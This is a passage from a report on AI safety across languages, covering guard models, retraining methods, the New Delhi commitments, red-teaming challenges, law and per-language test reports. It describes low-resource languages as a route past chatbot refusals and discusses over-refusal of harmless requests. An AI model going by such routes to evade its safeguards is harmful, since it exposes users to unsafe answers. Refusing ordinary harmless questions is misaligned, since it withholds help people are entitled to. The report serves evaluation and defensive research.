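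The guard model's advantage may be smaller in practice. The test scenarios were new to it, but they came from largely the same process as its training data, with Grok 3 writing the requests in English first. Real users may phrase their requests quite differently. Naming the type of harm was also much harder than spotting harm, and even the best commercial models had an F1 of only about 59% on naming the type.

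The AfriGuard dataset can also improve chatbots themselves. Training a small chatbot, Tiny Aya Earth, on the dataset's requests and replies made it better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones in the African languages, raising its F1 from 75.5% to 86.8%. Before training, it often failed to help with harmful requests only because its writing was so poor, which Azime and colleagues call "incidental non-assistance". Afterwards, it more often refused properly or redirected the user. The same training was less successful with a 4-billion-parameter African version of Qwen, which became worse at naming the type of harm.

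Automatic tests have trouble telling a refusal from a useless reply, so the team also trained a refusal detector. It scored above 90% F1 in both English and the African languages, compared with less than 70% for an existing multilingual detector.

Guard models for other regions have also had good results. Lemofouet and colleagues report that SEALGuard, trained on 266,000 requests for Southeast Asia, improved the rate of successful defence by 48% over Llama Guard. ConsistentGuard beat larger classifiers after training on only 1,000 examples and how to reason about them.

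### Translating into English before screening

A developer without a guard model for Hausa can translate each message into English and pass the translation to an English classifier. This requires a translation system but no safety data in Hausa. The chatbot can still work with the original message.

The evidence for this approach is mixed. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Bell and colleagues in which translating text before classifying it worked better than using multilingual classifiers to detect toxicity in most low-resource languages. But in Chala's study of Ethiopian posts, Perspective API missed most of the hate speech even with human translations. Good translation therefore doesn't help much if the English classifier doesn't recognise local forms of hate speech.

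In AfriGuard, most open models classified the English versions of requests better than the African-language ones. This gap may overstate how much translation would help, because the English versions were the originals. A real system would have to translate from Hausa or Twi, which would introduce errors that the originals didn't contain.

*Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) raises several objections to translating messages before screening them. Translation adds delay and cost, which most affect people with slow connections and little money. Text in some scripts already costs up to 5.6 times as much to process because models split it into more pieces. Translation can also remove the dialect, euphemism or context that shows whether a message is harmful, and it gives an attacker another component to exploit.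 These are good reasons not to rely on translation alone, but it may still be better than no screening in a language that has no guard model.

### Choosing between the remedies

What a developer can do depends largely on the data and access available:

| Remedy | Data needed | Access needed | Languages tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Labelled texts and perturbed copies | Training the classifier | Bengali |
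| Local safety data | Local or carefully adapted examples; 386,661 in the largest case | Training a guard model or chatbot | Nine in the largest case, including Hindi and Thai |
| Imitating o1-mini's refusals | About 28,000 requests with replies | Training the chatbot | Ten, including Swahili and Javanese |
| Reward-gap training | 100 pairs of answers, translated into each language | Training the chatbot | Seven, including Bengali and Swahili |
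| Self-distillation | Translated harmful requests, no answers | Training the chatbot | Ten, four of them used in training |
| Editing attention heads | Translated simple tasks and a set of harmful answers | The chatbot's parameters | Twelve, including Tamil and Telugu |
| Separate African guard model | About 2,000 checked requests per language, plus generated ones | Messages only | Ten African languages and English |
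| Translating before screening | A translation system and an English classifier | Messages only | Several, including Amharic and Afan Oromo |

Self-distillation has the strongest results for someone who can train an open chatbot, and it needs little data, provided the model already writes the language reasonably well. A small guard model trained on local examples looks like the best option for someone using a commercial chatbot. Using both can help, since a guard model may catch requests that a retrained chatbot would still answer. But it also adds to the number of harmless messages refused, because either one can block them.

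### Can later training be enough?

Lucas and colleagues argue that safety training added after pretraining can't close the gap on its own. They rely mainly on Shen and colleagues' findings that safety training created most of the gap in Llama 2, and that reward models' judgements are no better than chance in low-resource languages. Using more computing power to train a chatbot on those judgements doesn't fix the problem. They conclude that developers should build safety into pretraining, let communities help define harm, and publish rates of false refusal alongside rates of unsafe answers.

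The gains from newer methods are strong evidence against the first part of this argument. A reward model whose scores are guesswork hinders only the methods that use one. Reward-gap training and self-distillation take their training signal from the chatbot's own behaviour in English, and both greatly reduced failures in Swahili without changing pretraining.

The evidence for intervening during pretraining is also weaker than it looks. Lucas and colleagues, citing the Aya work, credit safety context distillation during pretraining with reducing harm by 78% to 89%. But Aya's developers applied the distillation after pretraining, to the finished chatbot, so the result supports later training. The extra multilingual pretraining by Shen and colleagues, described earlier, did not narrow the gap.

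Lucas and colleagues also tested 20 safety classifiers on 50 dialects of English. Without extra training, average accuracy was 82.8% in standard American English and 67.1% in the dialects. Training on dialect examples reduced the average gap to 0.2 points or less. They emphasise a remaining shortcoming, a difference of about 6 points in missed harm for six of the dialects.

Their argument is much stronger for languages that a model can barely write. Qwen3 still gave mostly irrelevant or incoherent replies in Swahili after self-distillation, and adjusting its refusals would not fix that. It needs to learn more Swahili, either in pretraining or in long further training. Most of the large gains are in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which have far more text than most of the world's languages. These gains were also measured on translated requests graded by model judges, so better measurement could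 change their size. Later training seems to be enough to remove most of the gap in languages a model already knows fairly well, but there is little evidence yet that it can do so in other languages.

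## Who tests systems across languages, and what have they promised?

Most published comparisons of how chatbots perform in different languages come from academic researchers, who usually get access to a chatbot only after its release. Developers could find the same failures earlier, while they are still deciding whether to release it. Many developers have promised to test in more languages, but these promises are voluntary and vague, and the law requires little more.

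### The New Delhi commitments

India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at the India AI Impact Summit on 19 February 2026. The first of the two commitments is to publish anonymised information about how people use AI. The second, "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", is about whether systems work across languages, cultures and real uses. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) reports that the signatories will work with governments and local organisations to develop datasets, benchmarks and expertise for under-represented languages. They keep "flexibility" in their choice of tools and methods, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026).

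The second commitment is easy to keep. It covers general performance, so a company could satisfy it by measuring how accurately its chatbot answers questions in Hindi, without checking whether the chatbot refuses harmful requests in Hindi. It also sets no minimum number of languages. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) says companies should publish the usage data by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, but mentions no deadline for the evaluations.

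The Asia Group, a consultancy, lists eleven signatories: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and the Indian organisations Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. The list may be incomplete, since the minister called twelve leaders to the stage, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026). The list doesn't include xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba, whose Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen models appear in many of the tests described earlier. Alibaba's absence matters because anyone, including companies that have promised nothing, can build a product on an open model such as Qwen.

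Nobody can enforce the commitments. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, said that having any commitments at all was "a good sign" and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, objected that the summit's official results left out many of the dangers people discussed there.

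Earlier voluntary commitments give some idea of what to expect from those made in New Delhi. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies promised to assess their models' risks, set limits on intolerable risk and hold back any model they could not keep within those limits. These promises were more demanding than the New Delhi commitments, but IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) notes that several signatories still had not published the safety frameworks they had promised. Compliance with the promises on transparency and outside evaluation was also uneven. It will be harder to tell whether a company has broken the multilingual commitment than a more specific promise, because the commitment includes no languages, numbers or dates.

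### What companies have published

The Asia Group expects companies to report their progress through existing channels, such as the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary scheme begun by the G7 countries in which AI developers describe how they manage risks. The think tank Brookings studied the first round of reports and found that the flexible format attracted a variety of companies but made their reports hard to compare. This is a serious weakness for multilingual testing, which is meant to compare results across languages. The scheme was updated in May 2026, but the G7 leaders' statements a month later did not mention it, as Brookings notes in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

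In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, published the most detailed industry document since the summit, *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The brief cites the New Delhi commitments and acknowledges that safety training rarely takes place in languages other than English, and then only in a handful of high-resource ones. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 languages, and tests for the most dangerous abilities are especially concentrated in English.

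The brief also recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer in Swahili, the model may have failed to refuse or a guard model may have missed the request, and each failure needs a different fix. The brief's other recommendations would address many of the problems described earlier, such as model judges that nobody has checked in the language being tested. However, the brief contains no test results and doesn't bind the forum's members.

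The main public record for an individual model is its system card, the report that the developer publishes with a new model. System cards can be misleading about languages because they cover both ability and safety. OpenAI's 2025 card for GPT-5 gave separate general-knowledge scores for more than a dozen languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. These scores show that developers can report results by language and include low-resource languages. But they don't show whether the model refuses harmful requests in Yoruba, and the earlier results for African languages show that refusals can fall sharply even in a model that does well in English.

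OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures in its alignment tests, which check whether the model behaves as intended, does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Similarly, good results in one language do not establish that a model is reliable in others. If a card reports few unsafe answers without saying which languages the test used, the result supports a conclusion about English at most.

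Some companies are also working with local organisations. According to The Asia Group, Anthropic announced at the time of the summit that it would develop locally relevant evaluations in India with Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI. Partners like these could supply the native speakers and subject knowledge that translated tests lack. Whether outsiders benefit depends on how much of the results Anthropic publishes.

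### Tests by governments

Singapore's government has done more than most governments to organise testing across languages. In late 2024, its media and technology regulator, IMDA, ran a red-teaming challenge with more than 350 participants from nine Asian countries. They tried to make four models produce stereotypes in English and regional languages. The models were Anthropic's Claude, Cohere's Aya, Meta's Llama and SEA-LION, which a Singaporean programme built for Southeast Asian languages.

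The participants succeeded more than 1,000 times in the regional languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum, and exposed geographic, ethnic and gender biases that particular communities face. This was useful for discovering problems, since people who live with a stereotype are more likely to think of testing for it. But we can't calculate a failure rate from the number of successes without knowing how many attempts people made. We also can't use it to rank the languages, because one country's team may have been more skilled or persistent than another's. The challenge covered only bias, so it doesn't show how the models handled requests about weapons or self-harm.

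The joint test by government institutes, which Singapore also led, was closer to a measurement, but its report did not show which model got which score. Institutes may have to accept anonymity to work with developers, but a hospital or school can't use anonymous results to choose between products.

Groups outside government are also building shared tests. MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, runs a safety benchmark called AILuminate, which covers 12 kinds of harm in English, French and Chinese. It plans to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese. This would reach hundreds of millions more people, but none of the languages is African. At the New Delhi summit, 15 research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which may do more for African languages if it can raise the money.

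### What civil-society groups want

Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) wrote the fullest civil-society response to the commitments, *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*. They work for digital-rights and legal research organisations in the US, Europe and India, and held a meeting on the subject at the summit. They call the multilingual commitment "a massive step forward" because it recognises that current tests miss much of how people around the world speak and live, but they worry that companies will treat it as a "box-checking exercise".

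One of their main requests is for tests that fit the use as well as the language. A general test in Tagalog reveals little about whether a service gives sound advice on reproductive health in that language, or whether the advice accounts for the social barriers that women in the Philippines face. A health test translated from English might include too few questions about tuberculosis, which is far more common in India than in most Western countries.

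Bhatia and colleagues want local experts and likely users to help design and run the tests. Their example is Samiksha, a set of tests that Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project developed with Indian community health workers. The workers knew which terms patients use and how long patients want answers to be, which a translator working from an English test would have no reason to know.

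Bhatia and colleagues also want evaluators who are independent of the companies. Some developers give outside researchers special access, but this lets the developer choose who examines its model. They want legal protection for anyone who tests a model in good faith, like the protection security researchers have when they look for flaws in ordinary software. Companies that test their own models should regularly publish detailed results and tell the communities that helped them what has improved since.

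The case for publishing results seems especially strong, because published results let any speaker compare a company's claims with their own experience, while an outside evaluator can study only a few languages at a time. The evidence is weaker for the suggestion that companies consider smaller models for families of similar languages. In Lent's experiment on text classifiers, such regional models seldom beat large multilingual ones.

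### Does the law require testing in users' languages?

European law comes closest to requiring tests across languages. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, but doesn't specify the languages. Under the EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show compliance, tests should match what a realistic misuser could get out of the model. A regulator could argue that testing only in English falls short, since a misuser can choose any language. That interpretation would apply to severe risks, not to everyday failures such as bad medical advice.

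Under the Act, high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must also be trained and tested on data that reflects the geographical and social setting in which people will use them, as far as their purpose requires. For a system that reads applications in Maltese, this is hard to do without some Maltese data.

The Digital Services Act of 2022, an older law on online platforms, is more explicit. It requires the largest platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is, and how many moderators they have, for each official language of the EU's member states. The requirement covers at least one language with few resources, Irish, which Joshi and colleagues put in the third-lowest of their six classes. It doesn't cover Amharic or Hausa, however many people in Europe speak them.

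This duty is a useful precedent because it shows that a legislature can require platforms to report error rates for each language. A similar rule for chatbots would need more detail, since a chatbot's failures are harder to define than a moderation system's. Countries outside Europe could also apply the idea to their own languages. Ethiopia, for example, could ask platforms for their error rates in Amharic and Afan Oromo, although countries with smaller markets have less power to make companies comply.

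There was little sign of such rules at New Delhi. India preferred innovation to "prescriptive regulation", according to The Asia Group, and Nolan reports that the head of the US delegation, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised oversight of AI. For now, public bodies may have more influence as customers. A health ministry, for example, can refuse to buy a chatbot until the supplier provides test results in its patients' languages.

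### What should a report for each language contain?

No single standard exists, but the published proposals overlap a good deal. The Frontier Model Forum wants results by language, dialect or script, and kind of harm, along with how often graders disagreed, instead of one overall score. Lucas and colleagues would add rates of false refusal. Combining these proposals with the measurement problems described earlier gives a short list:

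| Item | What the developer would state | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Each language, dialect and script tested, and the supported languages not tested | "Multilingual" could mean French and German |
| Requests | How many there were, whether people translated, adapted or newly wrote them, and who checked them | A mistranslation could look like a safety failure |
| Grading | How often the model judge agreed with fluent speakers, in each language | A lenient judge could hide a gap |
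| Harmful requests | Shares refused, answered unsafely and answered irrelevantly, with margins of error | Gibberish could pass for safety |
| Harmless requests | Share refused | A chatbot that refuses everything would look perfect |
| Worst case | The lowest-scoring language and the measure used | A good average could hide a dangerous failure |
| System | The version tested, with and without its guard model | Nobody could tell which part to repair |

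Suppose a developer sends a chatbot 400 harmful and 400 harmless requests in each of three languages, with these hypothetical results:

| Result | English | Hausa | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful: refused | 92% | 81% | 55% |
| Harmful: unsafe answer | 6% | 11% | 9% |
| Harmful: irrelevant reply | 2% | 8% | 36% |
| Harmless: refused | 5% | 9% | 20% |
| Refusal selectivity (points) | 87 | 72 | 35 |
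| Judge's agreement with speakers (kappa) | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

The average unsafe-response rate is about 9%. Hausa has the highest rate, but it is only 2 points above Twi, with a margin of error of about 4, so the difference could easily be chance. Twi is clearly the worst by refusal selectivity, and more than a third of the replies to harmful requests in Twi made no sense as answers. The judge also agreed so poorly with Twi speakers that its Twi figures are hardly usable until people have graded the replies. A buyer in Ghana would need all of this information, almost none of which is in the average.

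Publishing a worst case tells people with bad intentions which language to try. For the most dangerous subjects, the Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping the test items private and publishing the methods and overall results. A developer could delay naming a weak language until it has fixed the fault, as companies do with other security flaws. These precautions don't justify withholding how often a chatbot refuses harmless questions in Hausa or gives irrelevant replies in Twi.

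### Is it too expensive?

No company can test thoroughly in 7,000 languages, which is the main objection to reports like this. But that's a weak reason not to test in the few dozen languages a company advertises.

A basic test of 400 requests would take 60 hours of work per language if a professional spends five minutes adapting each request and two speakers each spend two minutes grading every reply. At the $19 to $54 an hour that an earlier project paid for adapting requests, this would cost about $1,100 to $3,200 per language, or $57,000 to $162,000 for 50 languages. Managing the project and finding the speakers would raise the total, perhaps several times over. It would still be a small expense for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing, but not for a university or a start-up.

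Qualified testers are harder to find than funding. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a test about biological weapons requires someone who knows both biology and the language, and few people know enough of both when the language is, say, Khmer. Export controls can also limit who may see the questions. These problems affect tests on the most dangerous subjects, but they hardly affect a test of whether a chatbot gives safe advice about malaria.

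The forum proposes dividing languages into three tiers. A few high-priority languages would get the full set of tests, others would get basic ones, and low-resource languages "a minimum safety floor" and some research funding. The forum would choose the priority languages by factors such as the number of speakers, the variety of scripts and language families, and where threats come from. It would include more languages in tests of deliberate misuse.

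This is a sensible way to spread limited effort, but the brief doesn't define the minimum. If the lowest tier gets only a machine-translated test and an unchecked judge, the weakest tests will go to the languages where failures are most likely. The minimum should include some grading by fluent speakers.

Testing a random sample of the remaining languages would make them harder to overlook. Suppose a chatbot accepts 200 languages and is seriously unsafe in 20 of them. A random sample of 20 languages has an 89% chance of including at least one of the unsafe ones, so the developer would probably discover the problem. But the sample would include only two of the 20 unsafe languages on average. Sampling can therefore reveal a general weakness and roughly how common it is, but it can't show that an untested language is safe.

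Sampling works best if the developer doesn't know in advance which languages will be tested, since it could otherwise improve the model only in those. A government institute could draw a new sample for each major release and keep the requests private. Institutes could also share the work between countries, as they did in the joint test, so that no developer would have to recruit its own speakers of every language.

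Listing the languages that nobody has tested takes almost no effort. Knowing that a developer has never tested its chatbot's safety in Twi would help a clinic in Kumasi decide whether to use it, even without a full set of safety scores.
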